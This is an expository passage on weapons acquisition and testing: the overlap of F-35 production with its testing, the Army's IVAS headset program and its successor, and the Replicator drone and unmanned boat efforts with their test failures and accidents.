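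The services also wanted to replace aging F-16s, Harriers and other aircraft before they wore out. Eight allied countries were helping to pay for development, so the Pentagon's cost estimates counted on their orders. According to GAO's 2013 report *Joint Strike Fighter*, Pentagon analysts calculated that the average price would rise 6% if the allies bought nothing, and 19% if the United States also cut its own purchase from 2,443 aircraft to 1,500. These are real costs, but they depend much more on how many aircraft everyone eventually buys than on how early they buy them. They are also small compared with the increase between 2001 and 2012, when the estimated average price of an American F-35 went from $69 million to $137 million, including inflation.

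All these benefits depended on early aircraft needing few changes. The Pentagon thought digital design tools had made this likely. According to a 2011 Pentagon review quoted in Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon?*, the expectation was that "the need for rework of early procured aircraft would be modest".

The test plan relied on the same confidence. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2009) found that the program intended to verify only 17% of the aircraft's capabilities in flight tests. Laboratories, expert analysis and a separate aircraft carrying the F-35's electronics would cover the other 83%. The program had spent $5 billion on laboratories and models. It used 18 laboratories for development, compared with nine for the F-22 fighter. These 18 contained more of the real aircraft's components than earlier ones had, and engineers could work on several versions of the software at once.

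GAO thought the approach was promising but pointed out that nobody had shown that laboratory tests could replace so much flight testing. GAO's 2012 report *Joint Strike Fighter* noted that the F-22's software had worked in the laboratory and then had serious problems in the air. A simulation is based on what engineers believe about an aircraft, so it can miss whatever they got wrong or left out. Engineers also use flight tests to check the simulation. In late 2007 the Pentagon nevertheless cut two test aircraft and some test flights, because design changes and manufacturing problems had used up its reserve funds.

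### Orders and test progress, year by year

Before the first order, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) warned that production would begin in 2007 with less than 1% of the flight tests done, and that the Pentagon planned to buy 424 aircraft by the time testing ended in 2013. It suggested following the example of the F-16 program, in which the Air Force received a basic aircraft about four years after development began, then bought improved versions as the technology became ready. The Pentagon answered that its plan already balanced technical risk, money and military need, and that further limits on production were unnecessary. Congress still reduced the fiscal 2007 purchase, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* report of the following year.

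The table compares the faster buying plan the Pentagon proposed in 2009 with GAO's figures from 2013. It covers only American aircraft. The test figures show how much testing was finished in time to inform each year's order.

| Fiscal year | Total ordered, 2009 plan | Flight tests done, 2009 plan | Total ordered, 2013 report | Flight-test points done, 2013 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | under 1% | 2 | none |
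| 2008 | 14 | under 1% | 14 | under 1% |
| 2009 | 30 | 2% | 28 | under 1% |
| 2010 | 62 | 9% | 58 | 2% |
| 2011 | 132 | 34% | 90 | 9% |
| 2012 | 241 | 62% | 121 | 22% |
| 2013 | 360 | 88% | 150 (planned) | 34% |
| 2014 | 506 | 100% | 179 (planned) | 54% (planned) |
| 2015 | 684 | – | 223 (planned) | 74% (planned) |
| 2016 | – | – | 289 (planned) | 91% (planned) |
| 2017 | – | – | 365 (planned) | 100% (planned) |

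By 2012 the Pentagon had bought half as many F-35s as it had planned three years earlier, which should have reduced the risk a good deal. But it had finished only about a third of the testing it had planned to complete by then. The two reports measure test progress slightly differently, but not enough to explain the gap.

The percentages also make testing look further along than it was, because testers do the easier flights first. A test point is one thing testers measure in flight, such as how the aircraft handles at a certain speed and altitude. By late 2012 the program had completed 34% of its test points but had verified only 11% of the specifications in the development contract. Testers could not verify most of the remaining specifications until they had the final version of the software.

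The first three F-35 production contracts reimbursed Lockheed for its costs, so the government carried most of the financial risk. The Army had at least fixed the Sergeant York's prices in advance. Under the 2009 plan, the Pentagon might have bought as many as 360 F-35s through cost-reimbursement contracts. GAO took this as a tacit admission that neither side knew the design well enough to agree on a firm price.

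### A cracked bulkhead

In a durability test, machines repeatedly push and bend an airframe to reproduce decades of flying in a few years. The F-35B is supposed to last 8,000 flight hours, but in November 2010, after about 1,500 simulated hours, a crack appeared in an aluminum bulkhead that helps carry the load from the wings. Lockheed acknowledged a design error.

The error came from an earlier effort to make the F-35B light enough to land vertically. Engineers removed about 3,000 pounds from its structure and changed this bulkhead from titanium to aluminum. General Christopher Bogdan, who later ran the program, said the decision "came back to bite us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-35 Lifetime Channel*.

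DOT&E reported that the program stopped the F-35B durability test for about a year. Meanwhile, engineers looked for similar weak points and found many in all three versions. The most troublesome was a rib at the root of the wing in the F-35A and F-35B. Every aircraft in the first five production lots would need a modification there before it reached 1,000 hours. The Pentagon had ordered 58 aircraft by the time the bulkhead cracked, and it kept ordering more while engineers worked on the repairs.

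Vice Admiral David Venlet, then the program's head, described the result in Breaking Defense's *JSF’s Build And Test Was ‘Miscalculation,’ Adm. Venlet Says; Production Must Slow* (2011). The military was giving new jets to squadrons and asking for them back within a year so mechanics could spend a couple of months strengthening them. Venlet said the cracks did not make the aircraft unsafe and that fighters normally have them. This defends the aircraft well but undermines the schedule, which had assumed that the F-35 would have fewer of these ordinary problems. Venlet wanted to slow production and keep testing as fast as possible.

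Repairs did not solve everything. According to Capaccio's *Stagnant F-35 Reliability Means Fewer Available Jets*, the test office said in its 2018 report that the first F-35Bs might last only 2,100 hours. At 250 flight hours a year, that is about eight years instead of 32. The office expected some of these jets to start reaching their limit in 2026. Bogdan also said that engineers had changed the F-35B so much that the airframe in the test rig might no longer represent the one in service.

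Simulation had also overestimated problems. Computer models predicted major problems in the F-35A and F-35C, but Bogdan said that one and a half simulated lifetimes of testing had not found any that required significant structural changes.

### What the retrofits cost

Early estimates of the cost of repairing F-35s already built varied widely. In 2011 FlightGlobal calculated a range from $440 million, using Lockheed's assumptions, to $5.4 billion, using figures from a Senate report. The lower figure reflected Lockheed's expectation that the design would stabilize after 88 aircraft, while the higher one applied if all 543 aircraft due by 2017 needed work. Venlet said such changes would require four or perhaps five times the money set aside for them in the fourth production contract.

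In 2012 GAO estimated that retrofitting the first four lots would cost $373 million. A year later the program office estimated about $900 million for the same lots, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 American aircraft. The office expected to spend another $827 million on the next six lots, about $3.6 million per aircraft. From the fifth lot onward, Lockheed agreed to pay half the cost of known changes. Drew, writing for FlightGlobal, later reported a Pentagon estimate of $1.69 billion, including $500 million for faults that testers had not yet found. These figures are forecasts, and no comparable final cost has been published.

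The $1.7 billion is only about 3% of the $57.8 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on aircraft before flight testing ended. Lockheed argued that slowing production would also cost money, because the factory would become less efficient and the services would have to keep old fighters flying. GAO's figures partly support this argument. The services planned to spend almost $5 billion to extend the lives of 450 older fighters, and the Navy was buying 41 new F/A-18s for about $3.1 billion.

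More early F-35s would not have saved much of that $8 billion, though. Pilots could train with the first software but could not use weapons, and the first combat version was not due until late 2015. A squadron of these jets could not have replaced a squadron of F-16s in a war. The retrofit figure also leaves out some of the problems concurrency caused, such as late deliveries, aircraft out of service for repairs and delays in training. GAO also attributed much of the $1.2 billion overrun on the first four production contracts to concurrency.

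Officials could have bought fewer aircraft and still kept the factory running. GAO had proposed buying no more than 24 a year until testing had demonstrated each version's basic flying qualities. In 2011 a five-member Pentagon panel found no fault serious enough to stop production, but it recommended holding orders at 30 a year until Lockheed showed that the design was mature. Either limit would have left fewer aircraft to repair.

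### "Acquisition malpractice"

In February 2012, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying, called it "acquisition malpractice" to have started production years before any test flight, according to Time's *The Pentagon’s Top Weapons Buyer Wrote This Headline*. He blamed "optimistic predictions" that design tools and simulations would prevent surprises in testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Concurrency Was Acquisition Malpractice*.

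Kendall exaggerated the timing. A prototype that differed from the production design was already flying when the Pentagon placed its first order in 2007. The first test aircraft representative of that design flew in June 2008. But he was right about the assumption behind the decision. The 2011 panel found that testers were still finding faults at a rate typical of early designs in older aircraft programs.

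Although the program was badly planned, Kendall later praised the aircraft it produced. At his 2021 confirmation hearing to lead the Air Force, he called it the "best tactical aircraft of its type in the world" but worried about the cost of maintaining it, The Hill reported.

Supporters can also point to the F-35's use in combat. Israel said in 2018 that its F-35s had carried out strikes, and American F-35Bs attacked targets in Afghanistan that September, years before the Pentagon finished operational testing. These missions showed that crews could use the aircraft in war and that waiting for full-rate production would have meant fighting without it. They did not show how well the F-35 would perform against the newest Russian or Chinese defenses, and they gave little indication of how many jets were under repair at the time.

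### Whether overlap usually raises costs

The F-35 is only one program, and critics of concurrency naturally choose examples that went badly. The Congressional Budget Office's *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988) noted that many people blamed overlap for problems with the B-1B bomber, and some blamed it for the Sergeant York's failure. Others defended overlap despite its risks. Statistical comparisons of many programs have generally not shown that more overlap leads to more cost growth.

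Between 2001 and 2012, the F-35 program's estimated cost rose from $233 billion to $395.7 billion, even though the Pentagon planned to buy about 400 fewer aircraft. The bill for retrofitting aircraft already built is equal to only about 1% of that increase. Most of the increase came from optimistic estimates, difficult software, inefficient manufacturing and other problems, so it would probably have happened even if the Pentagon had found every fault before production started.

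The statistics are also too weak to rule out concurrency as a cause of cost growth. Major weapons programs are few, and they differ in size, technology and luck. In a sample of 20 programs, the correlation between overlap and cost growth has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Overlap could therefore explain almost a fifth of the variation in cost growth without the correlation being significant. Managers may also choose more overlap for designs they consider easy. If they are often right, the good average results of these programs will hide the damage that overlap does to difficult ones.

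The overlap between testing and production is therefore a poor predictor of total cost by itself. The number of aircraft built before testers find a fault affects the cost of repairs much more directly, and the F-35's managers could control that number.

### The Joint Simulation Environment

Unlike the laboratories that were supposed to reduce flight testing, the simulator that delayed the end of operational testing was meant for battles that testers had no other adequate way to study. They needed to know how F-35s would do against large numbers of modern fighters and surface-to-air missiles. No American test range has enough realistic copies of these weapons, and nobody can fire real missiles at a piloted aircraft.

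In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots sit in simulated cockpits and fight together against computer-generated enemies. The simulator has to reproduce the F-35's sensors, software and weapons, and how enemy radars and missiles would respond to them. An error in modeling either side could change who detects whom first, and so change the outcome of the battle.

Lockheed was originally going to provide this kind of simulator. In 2011 the test office reported that the program was still looking for the data needed to validate it and had accredited only four of the 28 models it planned to use to verify the aircraft. The Pentagon dropped Lockheed's simulator in 2015 and had the Navy build the replacement at Patuxent River, Maryland. Getting the F-35's software and models to work in the new simulator took years longer than planned.

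In 2018 the Pentagon expected to decide on full-rate production in October 2019, and it planned to leave some critical faults unfixed until after that decision, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018). Program officials thought it reasonable to fix some of these faults during production. By 2022 the program was still officially in "low-rate" production but was acquiring up to 152 aircraft a year, Defense One (2022) reported.

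The final tests consisted of 64 scored combat scenarios (Defense One, 2024), which crews completed in September 2023, according to Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full Rate Production*. Even if all 64 had been independent trials of the same battle and the F-35s had won half, the 95% margin of error on their win rate would still have been about 12 percentage points either way. The scenarios covered different situations, so testers had even less data on each one. Running the simulator more often would reduce this uncertainty but would not correct a mistake in its model of an enemy missile.

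In February 2024 the test office finished its classified report, and in March the Pentagon approved full-rate production (GAO, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, 2024). By then Lockheed had delivered more than 990 F-35s to the United States and other countries, according to Breaking Defense. The law had kept the program in low-rate production until the testers reported, but it still allowed Lockheed to build hundreds of aircraft. An unfavorable report could have led to repairs or changes in tactics, but it would have come too late to prevent the purchase of a large fleet.

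### Testing the upgrades

The F-35 was already changing when it was approved in 2024. Operational testing had evaluated a configuration called Block 3F, and the test office separately assessed early software from Block 4, a large package of new weapons and improvements. Most of Block 4 depends on Technology Refresh 3, which gives the aircraft a faster processor, more memory and better displays.

Lockheed began building jets with the new hardware before the software for it was ready. The Pentagon refused to accept them for nearly a year, and the full-rate production decision came in the middle of this pause, as DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* noted. Navy Times' *Lockheed running out of parking space amid F-35 delays, says watchdog* reported that the company was short of space to store the undelivered aircraft. GAO also found that the program's testing capacity was already stretched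 and would be strained further as the upgrades arrived.

Refusing delivery gave Lockheed a strong reason to fix the software, but it also left the services without new aircraft. In July 2024 the Pentagon compromised and began accepting jets whose interim software made them suitable for training but not for combat, much like the first F-35s more than a decade earlier. In September 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon had reduced the scope of Block 4 and expected to complete it in 2031 at the earliest. Testers will therefore be evaluating major changes to the F-35 for years after 2026, while Lockheed continues to build it at full rate.

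## The Army's IVAS headset: commercial technology on a fast track

The F-35's managers expected simulation to replace much of their flight testing. The Army took a different shortcut with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an infantry headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens. The Army bypassed much of the usual buying process and relied on frequent trials of each new version by soldiers. The soldiers identified some of the headset's main faults about a year after Microsoft started work. The Army still bought nearly 10,000 headsets but has since decided not to field any of them.

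### What the Army hoped for

IVAS was supposed to combine several pieces of equipment in one headset. Its transparent display would show soldiers maps, messages, images from night-vision and thermal sensors, and the view from their rifle sights. Squads would also use it to rehearse missions in virtual surroundings.

The Pentagon's inspector general examined the program in *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). The Army planned to buy 121,500 headsets, and its contract with Microsoft was worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years, including possible sales to other services and foreign governments. Supporters considered IVAS a model of fast buying because it had grown from a $23 million prototype project, according to Nextgov's *DOD IG says Army could waste nearly $22 billion* (2022).

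In the U.S. Army's *Army conducts major milestone tests in development of next gen fighting system*, a senior leader said that "the future is here - now". He said that buying new equipment had historically taken 10 to 15 years, while IVAS had been "just an idea two or three years ago".

The Army also had a good argument for involving soldiers early. James McPherson, its under secretary, told DVIDS, the military's media service, that soldiers had always had to adapt to equipment developed by engineers who mostly had no military background, whereas IVAS would be adapted to them. The Army called its larger trials "Soldier Touch Points". It collected more than 2,000 hours of feedback in the first few months and used it to plan the next round of work with Microsoft, according to the U.S. Army's *Third IVAS evaluation slated for July*.

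### How the middle tier works in practice

The Army bought IVAS through the middle tier of acquisition, which has two routes. Rapid prototyping is for developing and demonstrating a new capability, and rapid fielding is for producing one that needs little further development. The Pentagon intends each effort to take no more than five years. By law, a middle-tier effort is not a "major defense acquisition program", even if it costs as much as one.

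This route can work well when the technology is ready. The Pentagon rates technologies on a scale from 1 to 9, and auditors generally consider them mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 had started with less mature technology, some of it at level 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. A project to put new engines on the B-52 bomber also started in the middle tier, but is now projected to take 14 years to provide an initial capability. GAO recommended that programs either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

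IVAS depended on 15 critical technologies and had an initial schedule of 24 months, which GAO called aggressive in 2020. An Army research command considered the technology mature, but the Pentagon's research office rated the risk as high. Even if each of the 15 technologies had a 95% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be ready was only

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

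### What soldiers reported before the Army bought it

For the trial in late 2019, Microsoft supplied a version of its HoloLens 2 that it had not yet toughened for military use. Special Forces soldiers and Rangers liked using it to identify people of interest and translate text. But DOT&E reported that the soldiers did not consider most functions better than their existing thermal, night-vision and GPS equipment, and that they gave IVAS low scores for shooting and land navigation.

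The Army told Janes, a defense publication, that it had addressed most of the faults or would fix them before fielding. This was a reasonable answer for such an early prototype, and the next version was tougher. Army Times (2020) reported that soldiers and Marines used that version in October 2020 on a 72-hour company-sized mission that included clearing a trench at night.

In December 2020 the Pentagon allowed IVAS to move from rapid prototyping to rapid fielding and authorized the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets. It told the Army to fix the faults found that autumn and verify the repairs before fielding. After further trials in April and July 2021, the Army postponed its main operational test from September 2021 to the following spring. According to Janes, the planned changes included narrowing the display's field of view from 80 to 70 degrees, fixing a humidity problem in one component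 and stopping software crashes.

According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a version of the headset tested in March 2022 still had the problems found in the 2020 and 2021 trials with the night-vision sensors, the display, the field of view and the link to the rifle sight. Microsoft had improved the display on some headsets, but this did not make soldiers better at detecting and recognizing the enemy.

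### The 2022 comparison with existing equipment

The most informative test took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. DOT&E had approved the test plan. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition with both sets of equipment, by day and by night, individually, in pairs and as squads.

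The company did better on its missions with its existing equipment than with IVAS. This alone is weak evidence, because even if the equipment made no difference, the mission without IVAS had a one-in-three chance of being the best of the three. The case is stronger because soldiers firing in pairs also hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. But the soldiers were more used to their old equipment, so training with IVAS might have narrowed the gap.

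Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches, eyestrain, dizziness or neck strain. DOT&E's full report was not public, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft’s ‘mixed reality’ goggles left troops with headaches*, 80% of those who felt discomfort said it started in less than three hours. Together, these findings imply that more than 40% of all the soldiers had symptoms within the first three hours of 72-hour missions. DOT&E's public summary does not include how many soldiers had similar complaints about their existing night-vision goggles, which can also strain the neck and eyes.

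The headset's failure rate is harder to determine. The version tested in March met its requirement for the average time between failures serious enough to stop the system, but IVAS 1.0 did worse in the later test. The summary says both that this average had declined since 2021 and that it was improving, and it doesn't give the average in hours. Failures of individual essential functions had not become less frequent.

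Before DOT&E reported these results, the Army's head of acquisition, Doug Bush, said early data showed "positive signs", according to Defense Daily's *Early Data From IVAS IOT&E Showing 'Positive Signs' Of Improvement*. Nickolas Guertin, who ran the test office, urged the Army to improve the headset before wider use but did not call it a failure. A year later, DOT&E said it could not judge whether IVAS 1.0 was effective because the headset was not representative of the final production model. A better headset might have worked, but that made buying thousands of IVAS 1.0 units hard to justify.

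### Whether soldiers have to like it

The inspector general's audit came out in April 2022, before the Fort Bragg test. It concerned "user acceptance", or what soldiers think of a system's usefulness, ease of use and functions. The Army had surveyed soldiers after its trials and used their answers to make changes. But it had never decided how favorable the answers needed to be before it would buy the headset. Auditors reviewed 56 survey questions from the April 2021 trial and found both positive and negative responses, though the figures are redacted in the published audit.

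The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset soldiers might not want to use. The Army called this claim "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. The Army was right that the contract's ceiling was far higher than its likely spending.

The Army's other objection was that soldiers' opinions depend on fatigue, weather and familiarity with old equipment. It pointed out that soldiers had at first been reluctant to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and motor vehicles, and argued that an Army-wide minimum score could block a good invention. But the auditors were asking for a minimum suited to each program. For IVAS, the Army might have required that 70% of soldiers prefer the headset for night missions and that no more than 10% suffer nausea. Officials could still have overruled a bad result, but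 they would have had to explain why.

User acceptance is most useful as a test criterion when performance is measured too. If soldiers dislike a device that helps them shoot better, they may need more time with it. At Fort Bragg, soldiers preferred their existing equipment and, when shooting in pairs, also shot better with it, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for their opinion of IVAS.

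### What changed after the tests

After the early trials, Congress had cut some of the money for buying IVAS. For fiscal 2022, it withheld $350 million until the Army completed an operational test and briefed lawmakers. This gave the Army a strong reason to run the test, but the headset did not have to pass for the money to be released.

After the Fort Bragg test, the Army split its purchase between 5,000 IVAS 1.0 headsets and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better night-vision sensor. It left the more comfortable design for version 1.2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), the Army bought the 1.1 headsets in 2023, after the bad test results. Microsoft tested the technical changes itself while DOT&E staff observed some of the testing, but the Army never operationally tested version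 1.1.

The Army tried version 1.2 with two infantry squads in August 2024. DOT&E noted that the program's own staff ran that year's trials and did not intend the conditions to be realistic. The Army planned a proper operational assessment for April 2025. But that month, according to DOT&E, it approved Microsoft's request to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defense company, and canceled the assessment.

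The cancellation did not settle whether version 1.2 had fixed the headset's problems. The Army told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that version 1.2 had improved night vision and reliability enough but was too expensive to produce in quantity (Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*). GAO concluded that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed the poor performance in low light or the weight on soldiers' helmets. As for cost, the Army had requested $255 million for 3,162 of these displays, or about $81,000 each. At that price, 121,500 would cost about $9.8 billion.

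### Whether the early trials worked

The program cost about $1.8 billion, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), and provided no operational capability. Defenders of the fast track can argue that it limited the damage. Soldiers used a prototype a year into the project, whereas a traditional program might have spent years on design before any soldier wore a headset. The Army delayed its main test because of what soldiers reported, and it stopped buying headsets after about 8% of the planned number. The F-35 program had far more aircraft on order before its operational testing ended.

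The trials found the faults early, but no result obliged anyone to stop buying. The Army didn't need 10,000 headsets to learn more, because it had already planned to make 2,550 prototypes, enough to equip many companies for further tests. If it had stopped at those prototypes until a version outperformed existing equipment, it would have kept most of the benefit of the early trials and avoided paying for thousands of headsets that are now going into storage.

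The budget may partly explain the decision. The Army told the inspector general that it had based the number of headsets on the money available when the Pentagon approved rapid fielding. According to GAO, Pentagon programs in general have an incentive to commit money quickly so that they don't lose it to other programs. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, told a House hearing in 2026 that fast-moving requirements had led the IVAS program to adopt immature technology, which caused redesigns and delays.

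### The successor in 2026

The replacement, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), also uses the middle tier. In September 2025 the Army awarded prototype contracts worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a startup, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Elbit Systems of America is also working on the program.

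Competing designs are an improvement on relying on Microsoft alone. Anduril is developing a headset, and Rivet is developing smart glasses. Rivet's chief executive said the company has delivered its first 70 prototypes (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). In August 2026, Anduril said it had delivered its first-phase systems and recently tested its technology with the 75th Ranger Regiment (DefenseScoop, 2026).

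Anduril says its design draws on 260,000 hours of soldiers' input from IVAS, Seck reports in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*. Microsoft also had many hours of feedback, yet soldiers kept reporting the same problems. GAO expects Anduril to collect more feedback by having brigades use the old 1.2 headsets. This should help its designers, but a company that hopes to sell the next headset should not be the only judge of the results. The test office, which now oversees few middle-tier programs, has said it will report on SBMC.

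The new devices will also need harder tests if they rely more on AI. Anduril's software uses computer vision to detect and classify objects, and Rivet wants soldiers to direct AI agents that control robots and drones. At Fort Bragg, soldiers complained that they could not tell friend from foe through IVAS. If software labels people in the display, testers will need to measure how often it mislabels them.

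When the Army chose Anduril, company founder Palmer Luckey expected deliveries to grow to "hundreds of units", probably in 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On*. That many headsets would be enough to repeat the Fort Bragg comparison with a full infantry company before the Army orders thousands.

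## Drones and unmanned ships, 2020 to 2026

IVAS was one product from one company, but in August 2023 the Pentagon tried to speed up the purchase of a whole class of weapons. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, through an initiative called Replicator. The systems would include flying drones and unmanned boats, and would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose many of them.

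The idea for Replicator came partly from Ukraine, which was using perhaps 10,000 cheap unmanned systems a month against a larger army, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. A cheap drone can also make an enemy waste an expensive interceptor.

### How the Pentagon chose the systems

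Hicks announced the deadline before anyone had chosen the systems. *Move Fast and Scale*, a history of Replicator that Hicks wrote with Sherman, her former speechwriter, explains that this was deliberate. The two had watched officials water down or delay earlier reforms, so they told few people beforehand and made the goal public at once. A small team had checked that the services were already working on enough promising drones to make the goal look achievable.

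The services and regional commands then nominated systems, and Hicks approved the first group that December. Matching systems to military needs normally takes one to two years. Hicks saved time by having officials confirm each need together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office. She insisted that this was not concurrency. "We know what acquisition malpractice looks like, and Replicator isn't it," she said in 2024, echoing Frank Kendall's criticism of the F-35.

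Hicks was right that faster paperwork doesn't make a drone less tested, but some of the nominated systems were unfinished, as she and Sherman acknowledge in a footnote. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the program, that three of the dozen or so systems had been incomplete or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. Some of these people said that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated Replicator, had not rigorously tested drones and software before buying them. Others involved considered the effort largely a success.

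Replicator's supporters have a good precedent for moving fast. During the Iraq war, Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed the Pentagon to buy thousands of mine-resistant trucks called MRAPs while it was still testing them. Casualties were about 75% lower in MRAPs than in Humvees. GAO judged the approach a success, but noted that the program used only proven technologies and kept its requirements to a minimum. The trucks needed no new software to work together, whereas Replicator's drones were supposed to coordinate with drones from other companies, some of them far from any operator.

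The deadline could also favor older equipment. One of the first drones selected was the Switchblade 600, which circles over an area before diving into a target. According to the Journal's sources, an Army intelligence analysis suggested that it would be vulnerable to jamming. Its maker, AeroVironment, said it had greatly improved the drone after its experience in Ukraine, but the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because switching would have caused delays.

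### What had arrived by August 2025

The Pentagon delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline instead of thousands. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had run Replicator's first phase until that summer, said thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025, but that they cannot say whether it met its goal on time.

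Delays may also have had causes other than testing. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. High winds and wildfires in California also forced AeroVironment to stop work at times. Replicator was inexpensive by Pentagon standards, at about $1 billion over two years, so even a partial failure would have cost much less than the mistakes in the F-35 program.

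The number of drones delivered does not show whether they would be useful in the Pacific. The Congressional Research Service asked whether they had enough range and could cope with the weather there, and whether the Pentagon would follow its own directive on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of whether the first group met the needs of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is classified, and no redacted version exists.

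Hicks and Sherman defend the secrecy as a way to keep details from China, whose state television ran programs about Replicator. That is a good reason to hide a drone's range or its weaknesses against jamming, but a weaker reason to withhold basic information about testing, such as whether anyone outside the program had checked the results. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads the Indo-Pacific Command, said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were holding live exercises for it in secure spaces. His opinion matters because his forces would use the drones in a war, but he gave no results.

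### From Replicator to a new military command

The Pentagon split Replicator between two organizations in 2025. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, took over the work on attack drones and boats. A new task force took over the second phase, defenses against small drones, and announced its first purchase in January 2026.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a much larger reorganization. A new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the command was meant to address a buying system that could not keep pace with technology.

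Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon would choose a commander by January 7 and have the command operating by October 1, 2027. Officials would discuss the command's proposed buying powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation, the Secretary could delegate powers he already had.

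None of the milestones Vincent described is a test. That omission is understandable in a one-page plan for setting up a headquarters, since the command could set its testing rules later. But the command will probably want large numbers of drones quickly, and if it buys them and also needs them to show that it is succeeding, it will have the same incentives as the program managers who postponed tests of earlier weapons. The best time to give an outsider authority over its tests is before it places its first large order.

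### Collisions and stalled boats

In April 2025, the office that bought the Navy's unmanned boats praised a successful demonstration of their control software as "a major step forward". In May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle when they failed to follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, a summary of the Journal's reporting.

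Reuters described two worse accidents that summer. In one, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the unmanned boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, where rescuers recovered him. A few weeks later, in July, an unmanned boat stalled off the California coast during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best ones. While officials tried to fix its software, another unmanned boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water. BlackSea made one of the two boats, and its rival Saronic made the other.

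A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and software from outside companies. Such faults are hard to find until engineers combine the two. After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the outside software.

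By then the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was making dozens of boats a month. The Navy could correct faulty software on all of them fairly cheaply, but a software update cannot give a small boat a much longer range. The Journal's sources also said that the BlackSea boats were not designed for complex, long-range missions in the Pacific, and that Navy officers had pushed for them without clearly understanding their limits.

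The U.S. Navy also wanted its boats to travel in swarms without human command, a harder task than that of the Ukrainian boats that had inspired them. Reuters reported that Ukraine's sea drones cost about $250,000 and mostly rely on a human operator with a remote control. The Navy's could cost as much as a few million dollars each. Ukraine's success was therefore much stronger evidence for buying remote-controlled boats than for buying the kind the Navy wanted.

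### Anduril's defense of failure

That autumn, Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described two crashes of Anduril's Altius drone during Air Force tests in November, one of them a fall of 8,000 feet. Reuters saw a gap between the company's claims that its drones were ready for battle and how some of them had performed in tests and in combat. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) took its title from Anduril's reply.

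In that reply, Anduril said that more than 200 engineers at six sites ran thousands of tests a year, and that critics had picked out a few failures. Chomsky quotes the company at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In one Altius trial, engineers noticed that a software problem was making the launch tube recoil dangerously. They stopped the demonstration, fixed it and flew the drone successfully two days later. Several unmanned boats had to be towed to shore because of a software fault, which Anduril said it had since fixed.

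Anduril is right that a developer who never sees a failure is probably running easy tests. The launch-tube problem was a useful failure because engineers found it before it hurt anyone and could trace its cause. In the 1980s, the Autonomous Land Vehicle's builders avoided experiments that could fail because a failure might have spoiled their next public demonstration.

A single successful flight after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose a fault appears in one launch out of ten. The next launch will probably go well even if engineers have changed nothing. They need 29 successful launches in a row to show with 95% confidence that the fault is now rarer than one in ten. They need fewer launches if they understand the cause and can trigger the fault on purpose, because they can then test the repaired system under the conditions that made it fail.

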